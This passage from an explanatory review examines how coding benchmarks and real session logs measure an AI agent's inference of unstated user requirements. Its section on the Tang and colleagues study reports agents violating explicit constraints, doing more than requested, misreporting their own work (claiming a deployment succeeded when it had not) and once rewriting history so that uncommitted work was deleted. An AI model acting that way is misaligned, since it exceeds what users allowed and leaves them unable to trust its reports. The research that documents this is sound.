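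In one task from Vuls, a security scanner, the agent must list the applications installed on a Mac. The original instructions included a rule to preserve application names exactly, so agents reported `Sample.app`, but the hidden test required `Sample`, and no agent solved the task. After the team added a rule to remove the `.app` ending, all five systems they tried solved it. The agents had failed because they followed the original instructions, not because they misunderstood what a user would want.

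When Dan and colleagues repaired tasks, they required the instructions to state any behaviour that the gold patch adds and a hidden test checks. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task, then had to solve the revised version from the text alone. This is close to the independent-expert check that Bercovich recommends. Claude Opus 5 resolves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, although the team cannot rule out that models have memorised some of the public fixes.

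### DeepSWE, written from scratch

SWE-bench and SWE-bench Pro use tests that developers wrote to check their own changes. DeepSWE's engineers wrote their own tasks, solutions and tests for 91 existing projects in five programming languages. They intended the tests to accept any implementation of the requested behaviour. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents. The Decoder reports that the change raised Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points and put it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

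Writing tasks from scratch did not make every task description complete. Yao and colleagues found gaps in 29 DeepSWE prompts, or 25.7% of the benchmark. In two other benchmarks with newly written tasks, they found similar gaps in 3 of 13 SkillsBench tasks and in both of the SWE-Marathon tasks they examined.

One DeepSWE task is to add alerts to Updo, a program that monitors websites. After a site goes down, the program must see a set number of successful checks in a row before it reports a recovery, and each report includes a count of those successes. With the number set to two, the recovery report could give the count as 2, because two successes triggered it, or as 0, because the count resets after a recovery. The reference solution gives 0, but all seven attempts that Yao and colleagues audited gave 2. The prompt has a rule for resetting a different counter but none for this one.

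DeepSWE's tests don't check these gaps, so the gaps are not unfair in the way that `get_annotation` is. The benchmark doesn't penalise a reasonable reading, but its score also doesn't measure whether an agent found the reading the author intended.

Tests that accept many implementations can also accept incomplete ones. Yao and colleagues wrote extra tests for requirements that the prompts stated or clearly implied. Among attempts that had passed the original tests, 43.5% failed at least one extra test on DeepSWE, 29.2% on SWE-bench Pro and 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified. The mix of models differed between benchmarks, so these figures don't rank the benchmarks precisely.

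METR, which evaluates AI models, reports in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that project maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests, after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The patches came from agents dating from mid-2024 to late 2025, which could not respond to feedback as a human contributor would. Even so, the result suggests that maintainers have requirements that neither the issue nor the hidden tests contain.

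### Lost skill or removed noise

The percentages from these audits measure different things and come from different selections of tasks:

| Audit | Tasks covered | Share with a fault | Fault counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2024 | 1,699 random tasks from SWE-bench | 38.3% | Underspecified issue |
| | | 61.1% | Tests that may reject valid solutions |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that o3 often failed | 59.4% | Serious fault in the tests or description |
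| OpenAI, July 2026 | 731 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, of which people or agents reviewed 286 | 27.4% or 34.1% | Any serious fault, including weak tests |
| Aggarwal and Hu | 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified | 23% | Tests that reject some reasonable fixes |
| | 731 tasks from SWE-bench Pro | 35% | Tests that reject some reasonable fixes |
| Dan and colleagues | 731 tasks from SWE-bench Pro | 19% | Tests that rely on something unstated, as the main fault |
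| Yao and colleagues | 113 tasks from DeepSWE | 25.7% | Gap in the prompt that the official tests don't check |

One interpretation is that the curators removed noise, which is plainly true of many tasks. No user cares whether a helper function is called `get_annotation`, and an agent that guesses the name has not understood the user any better than one that doesn't. Tests like the one for django-16667 are worse than noise, since they can penalise an agent for following the conventions of the existing code. Two results also support this interpretation. Pass rates rose after Aggarwal and Hu loosened the flagged tests, and agents easily solved the Vuls task once the instructions matched the test.

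The other interpretation is that the curators removed the skill that vibe coding depends on. OpenAI's reviewers rejected issues for being vague, and vibe coders write vague requests. SWE-bench Pro's requirements state behaviour that a thoughtful developer could have worked out, such as keeping a book's old identifiers. The rule that Dan and colleagues adopted goes further by requiring the instructions to state a tested behaviour even if any competent engineer would have inferred it from the repository.

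Both interpretations are correct, often about the same task. The scikit-learn issue raised a real question about what the `copy` option should do, but its test required a sentence nobody could have predicted. An agent that correctly inferred that the maintainers would want to retire the option would have failed along with one that never considered it. The original benchmark gave agents many chances to infer a specification but measured poorly how well they did so, and restoring the deleted tasks with their old tests would not fix that.

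The filtered tasks still require some inference. Aggarwal and Hu treat a test as fair if it adds only requirements that a careful reader would infer, such as a standard type of error or an existing pattern in the code. Their judges also flagged four supposedly sound tasks because the issue left details open, including the order of a list and the wording of an error message. Nearly all the leading submissions passed those four tasks. Agents may be good at choosing what most programmers would choose, or they may remember the answers.

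The audits don't show how many of the rejected issues required inference that an agent could have made. A score of 2 for vagueness could mean that the answer was in the repository, that only the maintainers knew it, or that several answers would have been acceptable. OpenAI published its reviewers' ratings for all 1,699 tasks, so researchers could sort the rejected issues into these three groups. They would then need new tests for the issues whose answers an agent could find.

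## Measuring ambiguity by sampling many programs

OpenAI used three reviewers per task to judge whether SWE-bench's issues were vague. For short functions, researchers can automate this by asking a model for the same program many times and checking whether the results behave alike. If the programs behave differently, the researchers treat the description as ambiguous.

### Grouping programs by behaviour

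The method has four steps:

1. Give a model the same description several times, with enough randomness in its output for the programs to differ.
2. Generate inputs for the function. A model usually writes the first few, and a script makes more through small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list.
3. Run every program on every input.
4. Put programs in the same group if they return the same output for every input.

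Nobody has to know the correct outputs, because the method only compares the programs with each other.

Suppose a model writes ten programs for the running club's one-line request for the longest name. In a tie, six return the first name, three return the last and one returns all of them. The groups contain 60%, 30% and 10% of the programs. Entropy measures how widely the programs are spread across the groups, where $p_i$ is the share in group i:

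$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.90$$

The entropy would be 0 if all ten programs behaved alike and 2.30 if no two did. A simpler measure is the share of pairs that behave differently, which here is 27 of 45, or 60%.

These figures depend on the inputs. If no test list contains a tie, all ten programs fall into one group and the entropy is 0. Such gaps are common in tests that models write. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, Mitsui (2026) built tasks that each left one choice open on purpose and had three models write 600 test suites for them. In 42.7% of the suites, no test could distinguish the two readings of the task.

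### ClarifyGPT

*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used this grouping to decide when a model should ask the user a question. If all the sampled programs fall into one group, the system returns one of them. Otherwise, it takes one program from each group, has the model work out which part of the description could have caused the difference, and asks the user about it. It then adds the questions and answers to the description and generates the final program. For a request to "sort a list of elements", it asked whether the order should be ascending or descending.

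The team tested the system on HumanEval and on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks that Google collected from crowd workers. MBPP's descriptions average 14.5 words, compared with 67.7 for HumanEval's. With GPT-4, the system flagged 140 of 427 MBPP tasks as ambiguous and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. After ten participants answered the questions, pass@1 rose from 71.0% to 80.8%.

The participants had not written the requests, so they worked out their answers from the benchmark's test cases. Some of the gain may therefore come from answers that revealed what was in the tests used to grade the final program. The gain was almost as large on a version of MBPP with about 100 tests per task, so the answers did more than help the model pass a few particular tests. The result still shows only how much questions help when the user already knows every answer.

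Mu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't suit functions that take images or files as input, or programs that return no value. That excludes much of what vibe coders ask for. For example, you can't compare two versions of the running club's website by checking whether a function returns the same text.

### Disagreement caused by coding errors

HumanEval's description of `longest` is clear, but the method would flag it as ambiguous. Codex made coding mistakes, so its eight attempts would fall into at least three groups.

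Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, use the same kind of disagreement to detect errors instead of ambiguity. If two programs give different outputs for the same input, at least one must be wrong. The chance that two programs disagree, I, therefore can't exceed the sum of their chances of being wrong. Since both come from the same model, each has the same chance of error, E:

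$$I \le 2E$$

With 16 models and ten programs per task, disagreement among the programs revealed errors in about two thirds of the tasks that had any (66% on HumanEval and 69% on MBPP). In the other third, the programs agreed even though some or all were wrong. The detection rate also depends on the number of programs sampled. For GPT-4o on MBPP, it was 40% with two programs per task and 81% with fifty.

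The inequality assumes that each input has only one correct output, which isn't true when the user would accept any of the tied names. So disagreement can come from a coding error, an ambiguity that matters to the user, or a detail the user doesn't care about, and entropy doesn't distinguish between these causes.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, separated some of these effects by comparing clear and ambiguous versions of the same tasks. They used a model to rewrite the descriptions and checked a core set of 1,312 rewrites by hand. On HumanEval tasks, ambiguity raised the share of program pairs with different test results from 14% to 28% for GPT-4 and from 7% to 17% for DeepSeek-V3. But for CodeLlama, a weak model from 2023, half the pairs already disagreed on clear descriptions from a harder benchmark, and ambiguity did not increase that share. A single disagreement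 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the model's programs disagree on clear requests.

### Repairing the description automatically

ClarifyGPT needs someone to answer its questions. Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation*, tried to remove ambiguity without a user. Their tool, SpecFix, samples 20 programs, groups them and checks each group against any worked examples in the description. It then chooses a target program:

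- If at least one group satisfies all the examples, SpecFix picks the largest such group.
- If no group does, it takes a program from the largest group and has the model correct it until it satisfies the examples.

The tool then gives the model the target program, the rejected programs and their outputs, and prompts it for a small change to the description that would lead a reader to the target rather than the others. It samples programs from the revised description to check that they agree more and fit the examples better. It can repeat the process up to three times.

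One description included the instructions "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels". In 90% of DeepSeek-V3's programs, only the consonants changed case. The other 10% changed every letter's case before replacing the vowels, as the worked example showed. SpecFix chose the minority reading and added the word "Additionally" between the two instructions. Every program sampled from the new text was correct.

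Jia and colleagues tested SpecFix with three 2024 models on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, versions of the two benchmarks with more tests. SpecFix changed 24% of the descriptions, and average pass@1 on those tasks rose from about 46% to 61%. Across all tasks, the gain was about 3.6 percentage points. The paper reports an absolute increase of 4.3%, but its detailed results show that this is the relative gain. GPT-4o rewrote 120 MBPP+ descriptions, but 16 to 18 of the new versions lowered its score in each of three runs.

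The worked examples account for most of the improvement. On HumanEval+, GPT-4o's pass@1 rose by 0.9% when SpecFix was used only to make the programs agree, by 4.2% when it was used only to match the examples, and by 6.8% when it was used for both. Making programs agree removes uncertainty about what the model will write, but it can't show which reading the user wanted. Worked examples can show this, but a vibe coder's one-line request seldom includes any.

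Many errors also remained after the programs came to agree. SpecFix reduced the entropy of DeepSeek-V3's programs on MBPP+ from 0.12 to 0.01, but 18% of attempts still failed.

### Semantic collapse

Methods that rely on disagreement miss an ambiguous request if the model interprets it the same way every time. Richter and Papadakis measured how often this happens in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (July 2026). They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-32B on three benchmarks: 378 tasks from MBPP+, all 164 from HumanEval+, and 182 programming-competition problems from LiveCodeBench that appeared after the models' training data ended.

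For each task, the study sampled programs one at a time and compared their behaviour on the benchmark's own test inputs. Sampling stopped when a program behaved differently from the earlier ones or when there were ten programs. If all ten behaved the same way, the study called the result semantic collapse. Collapse is benign if the shared behaviour is correct and detrimental if it is wrong, but distinguishing the two requires the reference solution.

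One MBPP task asks for the maximum value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number, whole or decimal, but the tests require the largest whole number. ClarifyGPT would not have asked a question, because the sampled programs agreed with each other.

With the original descriptions, detrimental collapse affected about 3% of HumanEval+ tasks, 10% to 16% of MBPP+ tasks and 18% to 32% of LiveCodeBench problems, depending on the model. The definition covers any wrong behaviour that all ten programs share, so these figures aren't rates of ambiguity. For example, a model may understand a hard competition problem but make the same mistake in its algorithm every time.

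Richter and Papadakis then repeated the experiment with altered descriptions. For MBPP+ they used ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory versions from *When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Akli and colleagues, 2025), and for the other benchmarks they used existing underspecified versions. They also simulated ClarifyGPT's conversations, with a language model that knew the intended program answering the questions. The results for GPT-4.1 mini were:

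| Tasks | All samples agree and are wrong: original text | Altered text | Pass rate: original text | Altered text | Altered text, after questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+, ambiguous | 11.1% | 23.0% | 75.8% | 36.4% | 51.3% |
| MBPP+, incomplete | 11.1% | 32.3% | 75.8% | 32.7% | 51.3% |
| MBPP+, contradictory | 11.1% | 49.7% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 13.8% |
| HumanEval+ | 3.0% | 11.0% | 84.1% | 71.4% | 82.9% |
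| LiveCodeBench | 32.4% | 31.9% | 28.1% | 25.2% | 26.4% |

The altered descriptions increased disagreement on average, as ClarifyGPT's design assumes. But across the three models, between half and three quarters of the altered MBPP+ tasks still produced ten programs that behaved alike. Detrimental collapse rose to between 23% and 55% of tasks, up to 5.5 times the rate for the original text. The altered HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench descriptions kept their worked examples, which probably explains why their pass rates fell much less.

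Questions recovered some of the lost performance, but they also increased detrimental collapse. On the ambiguous MBPP+ tasks, the rate of collapse rose from 23.0% to 37.3% after one round and 48.7% by the end. Richter and Papadakis attribute this partly to questions that miss the main error. If two incorrect programs differ only in a rare case, the model asks about that case instead of the larger mistake they share. The increase looks worse than it is because the conversation ends only when all the programs agree, and every remaining failure then counts as detrimental collapse. The pass rate rose over the same conversation, so the questions were useful overall.

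More samples help only up to a point. If a model's programs follow the intended reading one time in ten, as DeepSeek-V3's did with the vowels, ten samples will all miss it about 35% of the time. Taking 25 samples instead of 10 reduced GPT-4.1 mini's detrimental collapse on the original MBPP+ from 11.1% to 8.5%. Richter and Papadakis calculate that it would take 300 agreeing samples to be 95% confident that any further reading has less than a 1% chance of appearing. For MBPP+ alone, that would cost over $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even then, agreement would show only that the model's programs reliably follow one reading of the request, and a person might read it differently.

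### The benchmark's reference as the user's intent

All these studies treat the benchmark's tests or reference solution as what the user wanted. In the MBPP task about the mixed list, many people would prefer the largest number, whole or not, to the largest whole number. A model that returns it is wrong only because the task's author had something else in mind.

Altered descriptions make this problem worse. In HumanEval's `digits` task, the program must return the product of a number's odd digits. The vague version from Yang and colleagues says "the product of the digits", so a model that multiplies all of them has followed the description correctly. Ten programs that agree on this reading would count as detrimental collapse, although the new description specifies a different program and isn't really ambiguous. Some of the increase on the incomplete MBPP+ tasks may have the same cause. A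 model can pass the contradictory versions only by choosing the same side of the contradiction as the reference.

HumanEval's original text has some gaps. The docstring of `same_chars` begins "Check if two words have the same characters", which doesn't specify whether "aab" matches "ab". A careful reader can still infer from the examples that repeated letters don't matter. SpecFix added that rule to the sentence. This case is better evidence of ambiguity in HumanEval than the 3% rate of detrimental collapse, which could come from coding errors.

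### Creating the disagreement on purpose

Mitsui points out that many open choices have no correct answer until a person decides, and proposes having a model list the choices that a request leaves open. For each choice, the model writes two throwaway programs intended to differ only on that choice, so the method doesn't depend on samples happening to differ. The system then looks for an input on which the two programs' outputs differ. The user sees both outputs and picks one. For the running club, the system might show a list with two equally long names and ask whether the result should be the first or the last.

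On 40 tasks, each with one known open choice, the method found an input that distinguished the two readings 92.5% of the time with each of the two models tested. The programs could still differ in some unintended way, and the final record captured the intended choice for 85% of tasks with one model and 90% with the other. Deciding which choices to ask about is harder. When Mitsui had a model review requirements for possible ambiguities, it found the planted one in all 30 reviews, but it typically listed seven points per review, and only 17.3% of all points concerned the planted choice.

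## What real users ask for

The sampling experiments used benchmark tasks and altered versions of them, and nobody needed the resulting software. Recordings of real coding sessions are better evidence of what people leave out of a request, because they include the user's messages, the agent's work and the user's reaction to it.

### The SWE-chat recordings

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a public collection of such recordings. They come from Entire.io, an open-source tool that logs a developer's conversations with a coding agent and stores them with the project. Each time the developer commits a change (saves it to the project's history), the tool also records which lines the agent wrote and which the developer wrote. Baumann and colleagues search GitHub for public projects that use the tool, download the logs, and remove names, passwords and other private details.

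The first release, in April 2026, had about 6,000 sessions from 205 repositories, and 85% of them used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By September the collection had grown to almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories, with more than 229,000 user prompts. The figures below come from the September version unless noted.

A language model sorted the prompts by purpose. The most common specific purpose was understanding existing code (18.2%), followed by Git operations (12.6%), then writing new code and debugging (12.1% each). Another 31.5% fell under "other", partly because the model saw each prompt without the surrounding conversation. HumanEval and SWE-bench test only whether a model can write or repair code, so they leave out much of what people ask agents to do.

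Real requests can be long. *RealSWE* (2026) reports an average of 1,427 characters, compared with averages of 1,672 to 2,776 in four versions and successors of SWE-bench. Length is only a crude measure of how much a request specifies, though, because a pasted error log adds many characters but no requirements.

The share of code written by the agent varies widely between sessions. In 41.1% of sessions the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed lines, and in 25.0% it wrote none, because the developer used it only to explain code, find bugs or run commands. The developer and the agent shared the writing in the remaining 33.9%. Sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code rose from less than 20% of the total in February 2026 to more than half in recent months.

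Baumann and colleagues call that first group vibe coding, but authorship doesn't show whether anyone read the code, so their label also covers what Fowler calls agentic programming. Many of these users paid close attention. In 36.7% of the vibe-coding sessions, the user was what the study calls an expert nitpicker, someone who keeps a stable goal and corrects the details. This was the most common type of user, ahead of those who made vague requests and left the decisions to the agent.

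### Corrections and interruptions

Claude Code users pushed back after about 46% of prompts. They interrupted the agent in about 4.5% of turns, where a turn is one user message and the agent's response. Claude Code stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns.

The study counts three kinds of pushback. In a correction, the user supplies missing information or redirects the work, as when one user pointed out that the agent had overlooked an available data field. In a rejection, the user undoes the work, and in a failure report, the user says that something is still broken. Users also interrupt the agent while it is working. One user asked for an update to a README file, saw the agent start running installation commands, stopped it and resent the request word for word.

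Agents mostly guess, and users correct the guesses. This can be sensible, because the median turn lasts about 20 seconds and users may find it easier to reject a visible result than to answer a question about a choice they had never considered. Pushback reached 74% for user interface work, where users can see at once that a result is not what they wanted.

The arrangement fails when the user can't see the fault. Baumann and colleagues ran an automated security scanner on the code before and after each commit. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 potential vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for code that humans wrote themselves. Some of that difference may come from differences in the kinds of projects. But users pushed back at about the same rate in every mode, so the additional flaws didn't lead to more complaints. Security is a typical implicit requirement that few users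 can check by trying the program.

### Seven kinds of misalignment

Developers usually make an opening request, look at the result and then give the next instruction, rather than writing a full description at the start. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this "progressive specification" in *Programming by Chat*, their analysis of 74,998 messages that 899 developers sent to Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two AI assistants that work inside a code editor.

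The same group later examined 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The sessions came from SWE-chat's first release and a larger set of chat histories that developers had saved in public projects. The group counted misalignment only where the developer visibly objected to or corrected something that departed from an instruction or an evident intention.

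GPT-5.4 read each whole session and listed possible episodes, with quotations as evidence. A second pass removed nearly half of them. In some of those, GPT-5.4 had flagged behaviour by the agent that the developer never objected to. Two experts checked a sample of 200 from the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% of the sample to be genuine.

An episode can belong to more than one category, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

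| Form of misalignment | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Violating an explicit constraint | 38.33% | Turning a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misreading the developer's intent | 26.95% | Building infinite scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages |
| Reporting its own work inaccurately | 22.58% | Claiming that a deployment succeeded when it had not |
| Writing faulty code | 17.82% | Breaking a feature that used to work |
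| Misdiagnosing the project | 11.56% | Blaming the cache for a build failure in a particular file |
| Doing more than the request covered | 10.20% | Editing code when the developer only asked for an explanation |
| Running commands incorrectly | 2.87% | Using the wrong file path |

The study traced 44.10% of the misread-intent episodes, or about 12% of all episodes, to a gap in the request. Underspecified requests contributed to 15.36% of all episodes, whatever their form, or about one episode for every eight sessions. These figures are uncertain because it is hard to determine why an agent went wrong. Two experts agreed on the cause in 65% of a sample, and the model matched their final answer in 72%.

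The largest category, ignoring explicit constraints, has little to do with inference, because an agent would do this however complete the request was. Some of the other forms do overlap with misreading. People who ask how a function works seldom say not to change it, so an agent that starts editing has missed an unstated limit. In 39.29% of the episodes where the agent did too much, it had also misread the developer's intent.

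Tang and colleagues find far fewer problems than SWE-chat's pushback rate suggests, about 5 episodes per 100 user messages in command-line tools and 13 in code editors. More than two thirds of their command-line sessions came from SWE-chat, whose first release had pushback in 41% of turns. The figures aren't directly comparable because SWE-chat's pushback includes messages that merely add information, while a single episode can run over several messages. A pushback rate of 46% therefore doesn't mean that agents misunderstood 46% of requests.

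#### Costs and changes over time

In 90.50% of episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Just 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one, an agent rewrote the project's history and deleted the developer's uncommitted work.

The logs contain a visible resolution for only 9.33% of episodes. In 91.49% of the resolved episodes, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 2.99% it corrected itself. The study's method exaggerates this contrast because an episode enters the data only if the developer objected.

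Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell. Better models probably helped, but so did a shift towards command-line tools, which have fewer episodes per message. Violated constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the remaining episodes. In code editors, the share involving faulty code fell significantly, but the share involving misread intent did not.

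### People and errors missing from the logs

These collections include only conversations that users chose to publish, which favours early adopters and excludes private company code. About 16% of SWE-chat's sessions come from Entire.io's own repository. In *Programming by Chat*, 67.3% of the repositories had a single contributor, and the median project had 15 commits over four active days.

The recordings also miss some failures. If a developer gives up on the agent's work and commits nothing, SWE-chat has no record of the session. If a developer fixes a line by hand without telling the agent, Tang and colleagues have no pushback to find. The most important omissions are errors that nobody noticed during the session, such as a club website showing members' phone numbers to strangers.

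People who can't program are almost entirely absent from these chat logs, since anyone who commits logs to a GitHub repository already knows some developer tools. Yet they are a large part of the market for vibe coding. The chief executive of Replit, which sells a vibe-coding service, has claimed that 75% of its users never write a line of code. These users may leave more of their requirements unstated and notice fewer faults, but developers' logs can't show whether they do.

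### A controlled study of 100 students

In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) tested how much the results of vibe coding depend on the user. They preregistered the study, publishing their questions and analysis plan in advance. One hundred students in Zurich used a purpose-built tool that had a chat window and a preview of the program but didn't let them read the code. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, wrote the programs.

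Each student tried out sample applications and then attempted three tasks. One was to replicate an application, and another was to add features to one. The third used a small program deliberately labeled so as not to reveal its purpose. The researchers avoided written task descriptions because students could have pasted them into the chat. A banner listed the features of the sample that students hadn't tried yet, so nearly all of them had seen everything the program was supposed to do and only had to put it into words. One of the researchers graded the finished programs without knowing who had made them.

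Students also took a computer-science test and a reasoning test, and wrote a short essay explaining a technical concept. Success at vibe coding correlated with the computer-science score (r = 0.39) and with the essay grade (r = 0.29). Controlling for general reasoning reduced the computer-science correlation to 0.28, which was still statistically significant, and the essay correlation to 0.19, which was not (p = 0.066).

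Better writers also wrote better prompts, and students with better prompts made better programs. Prompt quality could account for about half of the link between writing and success, although the study's design can't establish cause. The researchers had expected writing to matter most for the program with meaningless labels, because a model can't fill in missing details there from how meal planners usually work. It mattered no more there than for adding features. Unexpectedly, students who used language models more often did slightly worse (r = −0.26).

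In the two-factor model, these results mean that r, the chance of a correct reading, depends on both the model and the user. The same model, given the same target, did better for some people than for others. Computer-science knowledge helped even though nobody could see the code. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that training in breaking a problem into parts helps people specify behaviour, or that technical vocabulary makes their prompts clearer. All the students had taken an introductory programming course, so this study also leaves out the users who are missing from the logs.

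### CropChat, a benchmark made from SWE-chat

Recorded sessions can also supply benchmark tasks. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built SessionFarmer, a program that turns sessions into tasks automatically. They used it to make CropChat from SWE-chat's first release and a smaller benchmark from a company's private logs. Across both, 87.6% of the tasks depend on requirements that the user added, clarified or revised after the opening message.

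SessionFarmer works in four stages:

1. It groups commits that occurred within 24 hours of each other and share a session. A language model discards conversations that didn't contribute to the code, then divides the rest into episodes with one goal each. SessionFarmer keeps episodes that changed between 100 and 5,000 lines of code, excluding tests.
2. An agent rebuilds the software environment. It looks through the log for programs that the developer had installed but never listed in the project, and checks that everything runs without an internet connection.
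3. Another agent reads the complete conversations and writes a task statement. This lists every requirement still in force at the end and cites the messages behind each one. The agent can look at the finished code, but only to confirm which requirements the developer completed.
4. A further agent writes hidden tests. These must pass the finished code and fail a set of mutants, which are copies of that code with one requirement deliberately broken. A separate agent then attempts the task from the statement alone, and the test writer revises any test that seems to have judged this attempt wrongly.

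The first release of SWE-chat yielded 338 suitable episodes and eventually 242 tasks from 61 repositories. The best of 12 combinations of model and harness, Kimi K3 with OpenAI's Codex harness, reached a pass@1 of 39.3%. To pass, a solution had to satisfy all the hidden tests and a model's review of code quality, but the review rejected only 2.1% of the solutions that passed the tests.

That score measures coding from a complete description. SessionFarmer records how people reveal a specification bit by bit, but it gives the solver the whole specification at once. Suppose the club secretary asks for the longest name, later asks to see all the names if there is a tie, and the next day decides to leave out former members. The CropChat version would state all three requirements at the start. CropChat's statements average 374 words, nearly twice as long as a SWE-bench issue.

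The tests may also explain part of the low score. Lu and colleagues examined 30 tasks whose tests had needed revision, using another model to judge whether the solutions were correct. Even the revised tests rejected 34% of the correct solutions from one model and 49% of those from another. The rates could well be lower for the other tasks, since their tests didn't need revision.

#### What the opening message contains

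The 87.6% figure is easy to overread. It requires only one later message that contributed to the final list, and approval of a plan that the agent proposed can count. The selection also favours substantial pieces of work. A better measure of how much people leave out comes from an experiment in which Lu and colleagues had the writing agent produce statements from less evidence, then compared them with a separate list of requirements:

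| Evidence given to the agent | Requirements covered, tasks with several sessions | Requirements covered, tasks with one session |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 26% | 49% |
| First session | 54% | 78% |
| Everything | 75% | 78% |

Even with everything, the statements missed about a quarter of the list. Lu and colleagues attribute this to strict grading of paraphrases and to questions unrelated to the code. The drop from 75% or 78% to the figures in the first row is therefore more informative than those figures alone.

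An agent could not have inferred everything users asked for later. Lu and colleagues classified what later sessions contributed to the 34 tasks that spanned several sessions. New behaviour accounted for 36.8% of the labels, changes to an earlier requirement for 27.6%, and clarifications for 18.4%. An agent that delivered the original request was right at the time, even if the user later replaced that request with another. Clarifications are closest to the gaps that specification inference should fill, and some of the new behaviour may be too.

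Because each requirement in CropChat has a citation, researchers could measure specification inference directly. They would first have to exclude later requirements that came from users changing their minds. Then they could give an agent only the opening message and check which of the remaining later requirements its program meets.

### Replaying a session with a simulated user

*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) leaves the requirements spread across the conversation. The team at Meta selected 109 tasks from 11,260 recorded sessions, and 48 of those tasks come from SWE-chat. The agent begins with only the user's opening request. A language model plays the user, with instructions that cover the original goals, the later messages and the conditions for sending each one. After every agent turn, the simulated user intervenes or stays silent. For example, if the real user complained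 that the agent committed its work too soon, the simulated user should complain only if the new agent also commits too soon.

A second model checks the final code against a fixed list of weighted goals, and a run passes if it earns at least 85% of the weight. The benchmark separately reports how much correcting the agent needed:

$$\text{User Correction} = N_{\text{correction}} + 0.2\,N_{\text{nudge}}$$

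A user makes a correction by saying that the work is wrong or incomplete, and a nudge by only expressing doubt. Two corrections and one nudge give a score of 2.2. New requirements don't count, so an agent isn't penalized when the user adds one.

Claude Opus 4.8 did best of seven models, with a pass@1 of 63% and a User Correction score of 1.38. MiniMax-2.7 came last on both measures, with 40% and 2.17. The two measures correlated at −0.92 across the seven models. The developers' original patches passed only about 78% of the time, partly because some goals were to explain a decision or answer a question, which a patch can't do.

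User Correction comes closer to measuring the burden of a misreading than a resolve rate does, but it doesn't separate misreadings from bugs, because users correct both. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method works best with clear goals and gives limited coverage of ambiguous, open-ended tasks. They kept fewer than 1% of their initial sessions, and one condition for keeping a session was a clear, checkable outcome.

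The measure is only as reliable as the simulated user. Four people who compared simulated users with real ones mistook the simulated one for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) tested whether simulated users also react like real ones, rather than just sound like them. It ran each task with two agents, one instructed to repeat actions the real user had objected to and the other to avoid them. A faithful simulation should favour the second agent. With SWE-Together's simulated user, the second agent won 55.6% of comparisons, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. With SWE-WhatIf's own simulated user, it won 66.3%.

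Their explanation is that SWE-Together's simulated user has no suitable message to send when an agent takes an unexpected path. In 96.1% of replays, it at least once accepted the work or told the agent to continue without steering it. Some of this is by design, since the simulated user is silent by default. But in 52.2% of replays, the rival simulated user asked for extra work that the real user never wanted.

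Kim and colleagues also ranked five models on 58 tasks. The top model depended on how users specified their work, for example whether they gave details at the start or made requests as situations came up. The two-factor model predicts this kind of reversal, though each model attempted each task only once.

### CursorBench and short requests

Cursor, the company behind the code editor, builds a benchmark called CursorBench from its engineers' sessions. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) criticizes public benchmarks for prompts so explicit that they "bypass the challenge of interpreting ambiguous intent". The median CursorBench prompt has 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks the report examines. CursorBench's reference solutions change a median of 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 for two versions of SWE-bench.

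In one task, an engineer complains that a program reports "failed after 3 attempts" although the second and third attempts succeeded. The prompt is a few lines long and points to a section of code and some server logs. The logs contain unrelated warnings that could mislead the agent. The cause is a bug in a build tool, which rewrites the code so that an error from the first attempt carries over to the later ones.

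This problem is hard because the cause is difficult to find, but the request leaves little unspecified. The engineer clearly wants the program to stop reporting a failure after it has succeeded. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional article about Cursor's use of its models, describes another task that consists of an error trace and the word "fix". Again, a programmer would know roughly what the user wants. A benchmark can use realistically short prompts like these and still mainly test diagnosis.

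CursorBench includes some tasks aimed at inference. Version 4.0 added problems in "intent understanding", according to Cursor's changelog. As of December 1, 2026, Gemini 4 Neon led on version 4.1 with 65.4%. The leaderboard combines all kinds of problems into one score, so it doesn't show how well any model inferred what users meant.

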